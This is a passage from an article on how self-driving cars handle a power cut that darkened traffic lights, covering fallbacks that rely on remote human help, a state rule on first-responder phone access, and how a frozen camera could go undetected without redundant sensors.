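A fallback that relies on human help needs a next step for when nobody answers. For example, a car that gets no answer within a set time could pull over before it reaches the junction, if there is room. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size. From July 2026, a state law requires operators to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds.

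### A dark light and a false green

The power cut caused a loss of information that the cars could see. Their cameras worked, and Waymo says the cars recognised the dark traffic lights in the vast majority of cases. The trouble came from how the cars responded, so the incident provides little evidence about whether such cars would notice a silent fault.

Suppose a camera freezes while a traffic light is green, and the light then turns red. If the car relies on that camera alone, nothing prompts it to request help from remote staff, and it may drive into the junction. Hiring more staff would make no difference, because they would receive no request. Even if one of them checked, video from the same camera would still show a green light. To catch the fault, the car would need other evidence, such as a second camera or a LiDAR that detects traffic crossing its path.
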